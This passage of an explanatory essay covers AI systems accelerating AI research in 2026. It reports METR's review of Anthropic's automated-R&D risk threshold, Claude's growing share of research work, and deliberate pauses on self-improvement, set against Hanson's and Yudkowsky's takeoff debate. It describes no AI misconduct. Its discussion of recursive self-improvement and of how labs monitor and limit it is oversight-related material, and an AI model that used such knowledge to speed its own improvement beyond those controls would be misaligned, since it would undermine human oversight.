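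Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any given moment on its most-used internal platform, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. An hour of an agent's time does not equal an hour of a person's, and these agents still need a lot of supervision. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

Hanson's description of how progress happens has held up better than Yudkowsky's plan for a small team. Anthropic says that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. No company has left the others far behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead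 of Chinese models. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports these figures.

But the leading companies now resemble UberTool, the imaginary company Hanson described in 2008, which keeps its best tools to itself. By October 2026, Anthropic had three unreleased models better than any it had made public. When it let outside researchers study how AI was speeding up its work, it removed much of the evidence from their report. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

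Hanson expected leaders to lose their advantage because information leaks. If companies get better at preventing leaks while their private models speed up their research, their leads could grow. The gaps Amodei describes suggest that this hasn't happened yet.

### The speed of improvement

In 1998 Bostrom expected a feedback loop to begin once AI reached human level, when "AIs would help constructing better AIs, which in turn would help building better AIs". The loop has started earlier than that, with systems that are better than people at some parts of AI research and worse at others. People can now try to measure how strong it is.

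Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

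OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its figures on code and experiments, since the tasks that are hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' time. Limited computing power could also slow researchers down.

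Neither company's figures measure how much faster the models themselves improve. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold.

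Anthropic then invited METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to check its assessment. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

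METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, plotted the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on an index that combines many tests. Since October 2025, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall range, which allows for more than statistical error, was 1.3 to 3, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

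METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that none of these could explain why it had continued. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the effects of the causes simply add together, Anthropic would still be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

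The number warrants caution. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear answers, which real research often lacks. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

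Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model thought their own work had sped up far more than this. They told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they were right, the whole company wouldn't necessarily move 12 times as fast. If half of a project becomes 12 times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Drexler's engineers, working a million times as fast as humans, would likewise have had to wait for experiments they couldn't speed up.

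Before METR published its findings, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met it. Whether it had depends partly on how one reads a best estimate of 1.9 against a threshold of 2. But the change since August is striking, and the acceleration surprised some specialists. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

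The implications for the old argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky depend on whether the slope keeps increasing. If each point on the index represents the same percentage gain in ability, a straight line means exponential growth and a steepening line means faster-than-exponential growth (k above 1 in the earlier model). Nobody has established that the points represent equal percentage gains. A single increase in the slope could also come from a one-time gain as companies hand routine programming to machines, after which the line would be straight again.

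Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, with each speedup helping to produce the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Yudkowsky's 1998 prediction that AI would suddenly "snap" past human level doesn't match the record so far. AI's programming ability has improved through the human range over several years, on tasks that grew from minutes to hours long. His claim that a singularity would follow within an hour to a year of AI reaching superhuman scientific ability is still untested, because no AI has that ability across science as a whole.

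Much of what remains for people is judgement about which problems to pursue. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement by finding 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asking Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged the answers. Anthropic's best model from November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and its best model from April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. This suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose only moments when the human had made a mistake.

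People have also begun to slow the self-improvement loop on purpose, which the growth models of 1998 and 2008 left out. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that AI couldn't yet build its successor without human involvement but might soon be able to. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Anthropic also bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety research.

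Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. At 90 days, a company could complete only about four cycles of improvement a year, however quickly its AI worked. But each cycle could still bring a large gain, and a U.S. law wouldn't bind a laboratory in China.
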